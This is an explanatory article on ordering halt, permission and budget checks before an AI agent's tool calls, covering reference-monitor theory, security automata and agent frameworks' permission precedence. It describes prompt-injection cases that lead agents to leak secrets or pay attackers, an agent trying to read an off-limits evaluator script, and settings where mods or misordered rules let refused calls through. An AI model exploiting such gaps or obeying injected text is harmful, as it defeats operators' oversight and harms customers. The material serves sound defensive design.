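# The order of halt, permission and budget checks before an AI agent acts

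## What a guard at the tool-call boundary does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly requesting actions and reading their results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the requested actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or transferring money. Because a request passes through other software before anything happens, developers can add checks along the way. A guard is a check that can allow, refuse, change or delay a request before it runs. An enforcement point is a place where guards can check an action and stop it.

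Developers mostly want guards to stop an agent that someone has switched off, keep it to the actions it may take, and keep it within a budget. A shop's refund assistant needs all three, since it reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and can pay them back. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a "refund agent" among its examples. A summary of the guide by the auditing firm BABL AI, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, mentions large refunds as a decision an agent should hand to a human.

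### One refund, from request to effect

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model this message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which each call has an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The model's first call is to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, attaches the result to the same identifier and sends the whole conversation back to the model. With the order record now in the conversation, the model makes a second call to refund $60 to the card used for the order.

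When a model requests a payment, no money has moved yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The cycle of request, execution and result repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as running out of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

The guard sits between the second call and the payment service. It is usually a blocking hook of the kind *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes. The harness runs this function before every tool call and waits for it to allow or block the call. The coding agents Cursor and Claude Code have such hooks, as do the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. The hook is part of the framework and isn't involved in generating the model's output, so someone who persuades the model to request a refund only gets the request as far as the hook.

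If the guard allows the call, the harness contacts the payment service, the $60 goes out, and the model receives a line of text confirming the payment. The model reads only this text, which is the call's result, and doesn't observe the call's effect, which is the transfer at the bank.

If the guard refuses, the harness drops the call and returns the reason in place of the tool result. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) includes the log of a real case in which an agent tried to read an evaluator script that was off limits to its role. The hook matched the file path against a rule and returned a denial, and the agent received the explanation as its tool result. This last step is easy to leave out, but *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that can hold an agent's effects back before releasing them, points out that an agent has to learn of a refusal or it will carry on as though the effect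 had taken place. Without that notice, the refund assistant would tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### Halt, permission and budget

The halt check determines whether someone has stopped the agent or withdrawn its authority. It reads state that someone else sets and changes nothing itself. For example, a support manager notices refunds going to strange accounts and presses a stop button, which sets a flag that the halt check reads. In an April 2026 post on its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft lists "kill switches" that terminate an agent immediately.

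The permission check determines whether the agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this moment. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with such a check built in, where the decision to allow the call, deny it or prompt a person depends on the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force. The shop's policy might permit refunds of up to $100 within thirty days of purchase, to the original card only, and send anything larger to a supervisor. The call includes the refund amount but not the original card, so the guard needs some record of earlier calls and their results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called FORGE that keeps such a record. The paper's rules for a simulated retail help desk track each order's original payment method from one call to the next. A permission check can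 also use a classifier, but the result is then a guess about the call. If the check requires a person's decision, the call may wait for hours.

The budget check determines whether enough money, tokens or calls remain. If the shop caps refunds at $2,000 a day, the check has to read the running total, and something has to update it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, compares the request with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserves the amount in the same step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both pass against the same remaining money. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language and monitor for tool calls, counts an admitted attempt against its quota even if the tool then fails.

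Unlike the halt check, the budget check can change the system's state. Existing agents are weak at enforcing budgets. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms of a textbook operating system, and marked resource quotas among the 65 that were missing. It also points out that an agent's tokens cost money, which was not a concern for older operating systems. An agent stuck in a loop runs up a bill that is not refunded.

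### The reference monitor

The theory behind this guard comes from work on a US Air Force problem in the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everybody inside to the highest level. That was no longer enough, because a legitimate user could now be the attacker and write a program to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's solution, a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. The list is like a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and the permitted operations in the cells. The refund assistant's row would have "read" under the order database,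 "pay, up to $100" under the refund service, and a blank under payroll.

Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the validating:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs skips it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

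The report compares a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III, with this list. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the supervisor, which acted on the user's behalf with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not serve as the monitor, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze, and testers had broken into it repeatedly. Anderson had little faith in such testing as proof of safety, because the security of a system is still unknown after a team fails to break in.

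Anderson's requirements also apply to the refund assistant. If the assistant can edit the file that holds its own refund rules, the guard is not tamper-proof. If it can run a script that contacts the payment service directly, the guard is not always invoked. The requirement that the guard be small enough to analyze is harder to meet. A few dozen rules can be analyzed, and *Agenra* goes further by running its checks in a compiled core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. But a permission check that consults a second language model cannot meet this requirement.

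Three years later, in 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder drew eight design principles from the experience of the period. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses the picture of a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Two of the eight principles matter most for agents.

Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A refund that a recovery job re-sends after a crash therefore needs its own check. Because every access needs a check, Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier one. If the supervisor approves a $400 refund at ten o'clock and withdraws the approval at eleven, a remembered approval is wrong from eleven onwards. They saw no painless way to withdraw authority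 while it is in use, because letting the user finish may be unacceptable and cutting the user off at once may seriously damage the work.

How close real agents come to complete mediation has to be measured. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) starts from the fact that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

With fail-safe defaults, the guard refuses a tool call unless a rule allows it. People are more likely to notice a mistake that blocks a legitimate call than one that lets a harmful call through. Suppose a developer gives the refund assistant a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. If the guard refuses by default, the tool doesn't work and somebody soon complains. A guard that allows calls by default would let anyone use the tool, including fraudsters, and nobody would look into it until the accounts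 failed to add up.

Not every guard for agents has a built-in rule to deny whatever isn't explicitly allowed. When no rule in FORGE allows or denies an action, the operator's configured default applies. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, a call that no rule covers goes to the host program's normal permission procedure. A rule that exists but can't be evaluated, because the check has crashed or timed out, is a separate problem. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

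### Why agents need one

Anderson's attacker was a person with bad intentions. An AI model may request something it shouldn't because of a sentence it read, even when the shop is honest, the developer competent and the customer sincere. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when the model takes text in a document, message or tool result for an instruction. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model receiving the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any file together, without being able to tell them apart. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formally works through a case in which an agent's plan contains exactly one payment. Untrusted text steers the agent into paying twice, first the attacker and then the bill.

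The simplest remedy is to write the rules into the prompt. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to summarize a document and email the summary. The document contained an injected instruction to send out top-secret material. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent leaked in all five trials. With the policy enforced outside the model, it leaked in none and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials is very few, and the model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and by now old, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would follow such an instruction. Microsoft reports a 26.67% violation rate for prompt-only rules on a benchmark of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, but this is an in-house figure from a post introducing its own alternative.

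Li and colleagues find that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. This is the better argument against relying on the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the rate. The finding seems right, since the model can ignore the rules, other text in the conversation can override them, and testing can't cover every conversation.

Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and they assume nothing about its reasoning. This is convenient because the guard receives the same call and applies the same rule whether the refund assistant misread the order, obeyed a planted instruction or is pursuing an aim of its own.

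The guard can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. If the shop never stated that refunds must go to the original card, a correctly working guard will let through a refund to a stranger's card. It also can't correct false information from a source it has been configured to trust. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly.

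### Harm and cost

Safety depends on whether a forbidden action takes effect. A request for one is a bad sign, but it does no harm if the guard blocks it. AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, nevertheless scores some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the attacker's tool calls. Palumbo and colleagues ran it with an agent on GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defense. That defense alone let 14.1% of attacks succeed. Adding the guard FORGE, with rules about where each action's arguments came from, cut that to 0.9% by the benchmark's own scoring and to 0.2% when they excluded fully blocked attempts. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which the guard didn't check.

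With the guard in place and no attack under way, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and average running time rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. A stricter policy, which blocked consequential actions whenever the agent had untrusted text in its context, lowered completion to 33.2% and raised running time to 10.18 seconds. Its rate of effective attacks was 0.3%, which differed from the looser policy's by no more than noise, so the large additional loss of completed tasks brought no visible gain in safety.

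But refusals don't always reduce task success. In a simulation of airline customer service, agents had to follow long written rules about bookings and cancellations. Across agents built on three more recent models, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE switched on, and the gains were largest on tasks where FORGE had blocked something. An agent that is told why it was refused can go back and complete the task correctly.

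Some conflict between stopping attacks and allowing honest work is still unavoidable. According to *Kairos*, this is because whether an action is legitimate often depends on where its inputs came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance. A guard that can only allow or refuse an action therefore has to err towards refusing honest work or letting attacks through.

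In the shop, a $900 refund to a fraudster is a harm, and so is any refund that takes the day's total past the $2,000 cap. Guarding against these harms can deny an honest customer a $60 refund, cause an afternoon's wait for a supervisor, waste tokens on retries of a refused call, and tie up budget for a refund that never goes out.

The kettle refund must pass the halt, permission and budget checks. If the harness runs them one after another, does it matter which of the six possible orders it uses?

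## When the order of checks changes the outcome

The order of the checks often doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that before a shop's agent issues a refund, the halt check reads the stop flag, the permission check compares the call with the shop's rules, and the budget check compares the amount with the remaining balance. If the checks don't change anything, nothing else changes while they run, and the refund goes out only if all three pass, then the result is a logical "and" of the three checks, which is the same in all six orders.

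Before each action, FORGE, built by Palumbo and colleagues, takes a fixed set of facts, derives everything that follows from them under its rules, and blocks the action if the result includes a denial, even if another rule allows it. A finite set of facts gives exactly one verdict, so a developer can put the rules in any order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine that combines the scores π_j of individual policies into a single score, v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j). The order of the policies doesn't change this score, because the factors can be multiplied in any order.

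The order of checks can be irrelevant even when the checks make mistakes. Suppose two classifiers read the same refund and either can block it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives bounds on the combined errors of such a pair. If one classifier misses 10% of forbidden refunds and the other misses 20%, together they miss between 0% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If they wrongly block 5% and 8% of legitimate refunds, together they wrongly block between 8% and 13%. These bounds are the same whichever classifier runs first.

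The order of checks does affect how long they take if the harness short-circuits, which means it stops at the first check that gives a decision. Suppose a rule lookup takes 1 millisecond and refuses 10% of calls, while a classifier takes 500 milliseconds and refuses 20%. With the lookup first, the average call takes 1 + 0.9 × 500 = 451 milliseconds. With the classifier first, it takes 500 + 0.8 × 1 = 500.8 milliseconds. For two checks, the faster order starts with the one that has the lower ratio of running time to refusal rate. The engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* saves more time by running some policies only once, when someone registers the agent. An undocumented agent, or one whose definition has changed, never starts a task. During a task, policies that don't need the task's history can run before the engine reads the stored state.

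The order of checks also determines the reason given for a refusal. If a refund is both over budget and going to the wrong card, the harness reports whichever problem it finds first.

### What makes the order matter

The order of checks can change the outcome unless the checks only read state, the facts they read stay the same throughout, and every check must pass. Real guards break each of these conditions.

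In the simplest case, order matters because an "allow" ends the evaluation. Suppose the shop's rules form a list and the first matching rule decides. One rule allows refunds up to $100, and another blocks refunds to any card except the original. If the allow rule comes first, a $60 refund to a stranger's card goes through because the harness never reaches the blocking rule. Likewise, a stop flag has no effect if the permission check's "allow" ends the evaluation before the halt check runs.

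Developers sometimes want the order of checks to affect the outcome. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) presents a language for writing policies that constrain Java programs, with several ways to join two policies. "Conjunction" checks both policies and applies the more restrictive decision. "TryWith" checks the second policy only if the first does not allow the action. The paper uses TryWith to join a policy that allows only web connections to one that allows only mail connections. The combined policy allows both kinds, whereas Conjunction would block both.

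*AESP* also combines its checks with "or". An agent can hold several spending policies, which are checked in turn until one approves the payment, so reordering them doesn't change whether the payment is approved. A narrow policy can't overrule a broad one from any position in the list, so the owner has to avoid issuing broad ones. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a simulated control room for testing attacks on AI operators, uses order to protect one rule from an override. It has a language-model advisor whose veto can be overridden, followed by a lock against suppressing certain alarms. Because the lock comes after the advisor, it still blocks a forbidden suppression when the veto is overridden.

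A check that changes state causes a different problem, because its effect outlasts the call. The budget check is the obvious example, but *Agenra* gives a subtler one, in which the order of permissions inside a single check matters. An agent may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor searches a list of two permissions, the first for one deletion of B and the second for one deletion of A. To be more generous, someone widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the monitor uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B. But it can delete A again under the second permission, which the original list would have forbidden. Listing the narrow permission first would have let the agent delete both files, but it would not have prevented the double deletion.

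No method of charging permissions solves this in general. Suppose an agent has one permission for "A or B" and another for "A or C". When it requests A, the monitor has to charge one of the two permissions without knowing what the agent will request next. If it charges the first, a later request for B fails, and if it charges the second, a later request for C fails.

Stranded charges are easier to fix. *Agenra* calculates tentative charges, runs the other checks, and makes the charges permanent only if the verdict is "allow", so a refusal leaves its security records unchanged. Polymer similarly separates a policy's query method, which gives a suggestion and must have no side effects, from a second method that updates the policy's state once the system is about to follow that suggestion. This separation makes the checks read-only again, at least while the harness handles one call at a time,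 which *Agenra*'s proofs assume.

Other guards rewrite the call. Suppose one replaces an expired original card with the customer's current card during a refund. If the permission check has already run, it approved a refund to the original card, but the money goes to the current one. If the substitution comes first, the permission check receives the current card and can refuse the refund or send it to a supervisor.

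A check that involves waiting can make earlier checks out of date. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to approve a refund, everything the harness read before the wait, including the stop flag and the balance, is ten minutes old when the approval arrives. Rechecking the agent's general permissions isn't always enough. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can still be permitted to call a tool that binds an insurance policy after the decision to bind a particular case has become invalid.

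Finally, the order of checks can change what the agent does after a refusal, because it determines which reason the agent reads. For the refund that is over budget and going to the wrong card, an agent that reads "over budget" may try a smaller refund to the same card, while one that reads "wrong card" may ask the customer for the original card.

Agents do change course after a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational attacks on agents that use tools, compared two guards. One blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and 91.7% of the episodes with a block still ended in the safe state. The other blocked 32.2% of calls, and only 64.6% of its blocked episodes ended safely. The guards blocked different calls, so the gap can't be attributed to the explanations given for the blocks. In Ray's experiments, some attacks succeeded only when a guard was blocking calls.

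### Six orders and two refunds

H, P and B stand for the halt, permission and budget checks. The shop has $20 left in its budget for the day. Each check runs once, and the first refusal ends the evaluation. B deducts the amount as soon as it passes, and the deduction stands even if a later check refuses. H and B take no noticeable time.

The first refund request is for $15 to a stranger's card, which the rules forbid. The permission check rejects it in every order. If the permission check comes before the budget check, the budget check never runs and the shop still has $20 for refunds. If the budget check comes first, it deducts the $15 before the request is rejected, so the shop has $5 left even though it has paid nobody. The next honest customer who is owed $15 is then turned away. A fraudster could use up the day's refund budget this way without receiving any money, by getting the assistant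 to request forbidden refunds.

The second refund is also $15, and the rules permit it if a supervisor agrees. The supervisor takes ten minutes to answer. Four minutes into the wait, an operator notices something wrong and presses stop.

If the order is halt, permission, budget, the halt check runs at minute zero and finds no stop flag. The supervisor approves the refund at minute ten, the budget check passes, and the refund goes out six minutes after the operator pressed stop. If the order is permission, budget, halt, the supervisor approves and the budget check deducts $15 before the halt check finds the flag. The refund doesn't go out, but the $15 stays deducted. If the order is permission, halt, budget, the halt check finds the flag after the approval but before the deduction, so the refund doesn't go out and the budget is unchanged.

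| Order | Forbidden refund | Permitted refund, stop pressed at minute four |
|---|---|---|
| H, P, B | Refused, $20 left | Paid at minute ten |
| H, B, P | Refused, $5 left | Paid at minute ten |
| B, H, P | Refused, $5 left | Paid at minute ten |
| B, P, H | Refused, $5 left | Stopped, $5 left |
| P, B, H | Refused, $20 left | Stopped, $5 left |
| P, H, B | Refused, $20 left | Stopped, $20 left |

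Here the halt check has to follow the wait in the permission check, even though checking for a halt first looks more cautious, because a halt can be issued during the wait. The budget check has to follow every check that might refuse the action, because it changes the budget. The only order that satisfies both rules is permission, halt, budget. *AESP* applies the second rule inside each spending policy, where seven read-only checks come before an eighth that reserves the money.

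The order matters less under other assumptions. If the permission check is an instant rule lookup, there's almost no time to press stop while it runs, so H, P, B does about as well as P, H, B. If the budget check can return a charge, running it early does less damage, although the money is still unavailable to other customers while the supervisor thinks.

The order P, H, B also wastes the supervisor's time on refunds from an agent that someone has already stopped and refunds that the budget can't cover. Adding halt and budget checks before the permission check fixes this, provided the added checks only read the flag and the balance. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, has a preflight check that rejects work that won't fit the budget but reserves nothing, and a separate step that reserves the budget. A sensible sequence for the shop would be to read the flag and the balance, get permission,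 read the flag again, and then charge the refund to the budget. Passing the early budget check doesn't entitle the agent to make the refund. In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much otherwise acceptable work may run but never authorizes the work.

Even then, a stop comes too late if someone presses it after the last halt check passes, while the harness is recording the charge and contacting the payment service. Another halt check after the charge would narrow this gap. But if that check blocks the payment, $15 stays charged to the budget without being spent, as with P, B, H. Repeating the halt check therefore calls for a budget that reserves the money first and releases it if the payment is blocked.

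Some designs repeat checks as late as they can. The controller in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* compares the approval record with the current state of the case at dispatch to decide whether the approval still applies. *Matoi* (2026) checks current authority, expiry and revocation each time an earlier approval is reused. If the receiving system can't take part in a fresh check, the design must either weaken its guarantee by allowing a stated revocation window, during which a withdrawn approval may still work, or stop the agent from reusing the approval automatically. In its pilot with the code-hosting service GitHub, authorization happens immediately before the request is sent, but not in the same indivisible step as the change at GitHub.

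### What a monitor can enforce

The theory on combining checks seems at first to contradict the table. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and terminates it just before a violation. Because such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that some "bad thing" never happens, where a finite stretch of the run is enough to show that it has. "No refund after a stop" is a safety property, but "every customer who is owed money eventually gets it" is not, because however long a customer has waited, the shop could still pay.

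A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that no customer waits longer than an hour, because the customer's wait continues even if the monitor stops the program.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and program step. If the function gives none, the automaton rejects the step and the monitor terminates the program. The halt check has two states, "running" and "stopped", and no transition for a refund from "stopped". The budget check's state is the amount s spent so far, and a refund of r dollars has a transition to s + r only if that total is within the cap.

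Schneider shows that several such monitors running in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, regardless of their order. Order changes the outcomes in the table because the agent continues after a rejection. Schneider's monitor terminates the program, so it doesn't matter that the budget automaton had already moved to s + 15. A harness refuses only the one call, and the agent carries on with $5 left. Schneider also discusses notifying the program instead of terminating it, and finds that permitting either response doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce. But a charge left on the budget by a refused call can still make the shop refuse people it could have paid, even though it breaks no spending cap.

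Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to edit automata, monitors that can insert steps of their own or suppress a step without ending the program. These abilities make them more powerful and harder to combine. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker warn in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors* that simply running two such policies together doesn't necessarily enforce both. In one of their examples, a file-access policy closes files for the program, and a logging policy running beside it can't record those closings.

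They give a condition that rules out such interference. Let R be the set of actions a policy regulates, and E the set of actions it may suppress or initiate. Two policies may run side by side only if

R₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅ and R₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅.

In words, neither policy may tamper with actions that the other regulates. The shop's checks fail this test because the permission check can suppress a refund and let the agent continue, and the budget check regulates refunds. For such cases, Bauer and colleagues offer sequential composition, in which the second policy receives only what the first lets through. The budget check therefore counts all refunds if it runs first, but only permitted ones if it runs after the permission check, which agrees with the first column of the table.

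Polymer came later and reduces the number of cases in which order matters. Its Conjunction ranks the possible answers by severity, from "irrelevant" through "OK", "replace" and "exception" to "halt", and takes the most severe. If two policies would replace an action's result with different values, the outcome is an exception, whichever goes first. Order still matters when policies insert actions, because the first policy's insertions run before the second's and can change the second policy's answer from "OK" to "halt". In *PoCo*, Ferguson, Albright and colleagues later designed a language to address this problem, with ways to resolve conflicts between policies and to let one policy react to actions that another requires.

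### Gates before irreversible actions

Edit automata get much of their power from holding an action back and releasing it later. Ray asks what remains possible when an action is irreversible and the guard has to decide before it happens. In Ray's model, a gate receives the history of completed actions and the proposed next action, and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals leads to a violation, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence that complies with the policy.

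The first theorem characterizes the policies that such a gate can enforce when it is deterministic and can query a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that are always correct. The gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one sequence if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton can recognize its "good prefixes", the finite histories that haven't yet broken the policy. The automaton has finitely many control states, a limited number of registers for data such as a card number, and counters, which it can keep separately for each customer or recipient.

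One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would move the automaton into a bad state. The other half shows that this kind of gate can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions violates such a policy even though every finite beginning could still have been continued in a compliant way. The gate can't distinguish this sequence from a compliant one at any step, and it mustn't interfere with compliant ones, so it allows the whole violating sequence.

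Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate can't do this. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm.

Spending caps and revocation are both enforceable. Ray's cap limits the total transferred to any one recipient in a day. The automaton keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v only if the amount already spent plus v is at most the cap. A trusted clock supplies the day. Under the revocation rule, the agent sends nothing more once the user has withdrawn access.

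A later theorem in the paper puts both rules in a class that a program can analyze in advance. For any set of rules in the class, the program can determine whether they could ever forbid anything, using memory that grows polynomially with their size. Counters in this class only go up, and a rule can't compare one counter with another. If rules can use two counters that also go down, and can test them for zero, no program can answer the question in every case. This matters for the shop because a budget that gives back unused money has a counter that goes down. A gate can still enforce such a budget, but the developer loses Ray's assurance that a tool can always analyze the rules.

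The first theorem doesn't help choose among the six orders, though. Ray says the theorem ignores a block's latency, its visibility, memory updates, retries and side effects on counters. In the model, a blocked refund has no external effect and leaves the automaton where it was, so $15 can't go missing. The gate also decides in a single step, so an operator doesn't have ten minutes in which to press stop. The theory allows for a human approver only as an oracle whose answers are always safe, and Ray proves nothing about a fallible one. Ray covers the consequences of blocking in a separate model, where a block can change what the agent proposes next.

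### No experiment on order alone

The worked example shows that the order of checks can change the outcome, but it can't show how often this happens in practice, such as how many refunds a year would go wrong. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the order of the checks.

A few benchmarks come close to testing the effect of order. *NRT-Bench* lets a researcher switch its ten guardrails on and off independently, but messages always pass through the active ones in the same order. The benchmark's documentation calls that order meaningful and gives reasons for it, such as the need to establish where a message came from before classifying it. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) sets out a study that would disable permission filtering, validation and confirmation one at a time, and leaves the full version to future work. Even the full version would measure what each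 check contributes, not the effect of its position. For example, removing the budget check from the sequence halt, budget, permission wouldn't show that moving it to the end would have saved $15.

The missing experiment, a comparison of the different check orders, wouldn't be hard to design. It would run the same agent, tasks and guards under each order, with some slow approvals and some stops arriving partway through. It would measure how many harmful actions took effect, how many legitimate tasks failed and how much of the budget was wasted.

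*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests a stack of seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Any of the seven can block an attack, and some also change what the model generates. The stack runs in one fixed order, starting with the tests that need little compute. The paper treats a reordered stack as a new system to which the original results don't apply, so a developer who rearranges the defenses can't rely on the published block rate.

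## How agent frameworks order permission checks

Most developers take the order of their checks from an agent framework, a library that supplies the harness and the points where developers can attach checks. The frameworks from Anthropic, LangChain, TanStack and OpenAI each combine checks by a different rule, so two checks that work together in one framework can cancel each other out in another.

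### Six steps in Anthropic's Agent SDK

The Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents on its Claude models. It uses the same harness as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents six steps that can decide a tool call:

1. Hooks are functions that the developer writes, and they run first. A hook can deny the call or pass it on. It can also return "allow", which may save the call from a prompt later, but the deny and ask rules still apply.
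2. Deny rules come from the SDK's options or a settings file. If one matches, Claude Code refuses the call, even if a hook returned "allow".
3. Ask rules require confirmation. If one matches, the call skips ahead to the callback in step six.
4. The permission mode is a setting for the whole session. In "bypassPermissions" mode, Claude Code approves almost every call that gets this far. In "acceptEdits" mode it approves file edits inside the working directory, and in "default" mode it passes the call on.
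5. Allow rules approve the calls they match, apart from a few dangerous ones such as deleting a critical directory. Calls that never need approval, such as reading a file in the working directory, also go through at this step.
6. The callback, named "canUseTool", is another function that the developer writes, often to put the question to a person. It decides whatever the first five steps left open.

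In applications with nobody to ask for permission, "dontAsk" mode refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt. In "auto" mode, a classifier reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run.

Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, however specific either one is. If the shop denies all its payment tools but allows the one that looks up a refund's status, the lookup fails too. Claude Code sorts rules by type, so an allow rule can't override a deny rule by coming first, as it could in a plain first-match list. Position still matters for exceptions to denied file paths. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permissions, a rule that exempts one file from a block works only if it comes after the block.

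The same precedence holds between settings files. A company, a user and a project can each have rules, and a deny in any of them overrides an allow in the others. Claude Code also checks each part of a shell command. Every part needs approval, and one denied part blocks the whole command. When someone opens an unfamiliar project, its deny and ask rules apply at once, but its allow rules apply only after the person agrees to trust the folder. A developer can therefore add a restriction without first reading everyone else's permissions. However, anyone who wants an exception to a deny rule has to narrow that rule, because an allow rule can't override it.

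The one way around a deny rule is a "mod", an extension that can return its own answer after the hooks have run. On a computer with company-managed settings, or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login, a denied call stays denied by default even if a mod approves it. Otherwise, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused. So on a personal setup, the protection from deny rules depends on which mods the user chooses to install.

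### The callback that never runs

Developers can easily miss that the callback runs last. An option named "allowedTools" creates allow rules, but it doesn't stop the agent from requesting unlisted tools. Suppose the shop's developer mistakes it for a list of the only tools the agent can use, adds the refund tool to it, and writes the $100 refund limit into the callback. Step five then approves every refund, so the callback never runs. A $900 refund goes out without an error because every step worked as designed.

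The TypeScript version of the SDK now warns about this with the code CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED if a developer supplies a callback and also either turns on bypassPermissions mode or puts a bare tool name in allowedTools. The warning appears once, when the application sets up the query, and doesn't block anything.

The warning also doesn't appear for acceptEdits mode, for allow rules that cover only part of a tool (such as certain shell commands), or for allow rules that come from settings files, which the SDK can't detect. The callback therefore may not receive every call even when the developer gets no warning.

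Anthropic recommends moving such checks into a hook, which also runs for calls that a later step would approve. This works for the $100 limit, but a hook that deducts money from the day's budget runs before the deny and ask rules, so the money stays deducted if a later step refuses the call. Deducting in the callback would avoid this but miss every refund that an earlier step approved. The hook can safely read the balance, but the deduction has to come after the last permission step, for instance inside the refund tool.

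### When allow rules came before ask rules

A year earlier, the November 2025 version of Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* listed hooks and deny rules first, followed by allow rules, ask rules, the permission mode and the callback. The later version puts ask rules before allow rules, which changes the outcome for any call that matches one of each.

Suppose the shop has a broad allow rule for all its support tools and an ask rule for the refund tool. With allow rules first, the broad rule approves the refund and the ask rule never has any effect. With ask rules first, the refund needs confirmation. The reverse combination, a broad ask rule with a narrow allow rule, also comes out differently:

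| Rules | Allow before ask (November 2025) | Ask before allow (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all support tools, ask before refunds | Refunds go out without a prompt | Every refund needs confirmation |
| Ask before all support tools, allow order lookups | Lookups run without a prompt | Every lookup needs confirmation |

The older order is more convenient in the second row because it lets a developer require confirmation in general and then exempt harmless tools. But the newer order is safer because people notice an unnecessary prompt but not a missing one, which is the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave for refusing access by default.

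By March 2026, Anthropic had changed the documented order, putting the mode check before the allow rules. Its list of five steps left out ask rules, but a note further down the page put them before the mode check. Anthropic doesn't mention a change in behavior in any of the three versions, so it isn't clear whether it changed the software or only the description.

The November 2026 pages give version numbers for many other changes, including a change to what a key combination does in a permission prompt. The lack of one here suggests that only the description changed, but this is weak evidence. Running a release from November 2025 with both kinds of rule in place could settle the question.

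Even under the newer order, an ask rule doesn't always produce a prompt. Developers can turn on sandboxing, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt, so by default an ask rule covering all shell commands doesn't apply to most commands that run inside it. An ask rule for particular commands, such as those that publish code, still applies.

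### LangChain runs the list in both directions

LangChain calls its guards middleware. Each piece of middleware has functions, called hooks, that run at set points around the model and its tools. The developer passes the middleware to the agent as a list. According to LangChain, "before" hooks run from first to last, "after" hooks run from last to first, and wrappers nest, so the first one on the list encloses all the others.

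LangChain advises developers to "place critical middleware first in the list". That makes sense for before hooks, but the first middleware in the list runs last in the after hooks.

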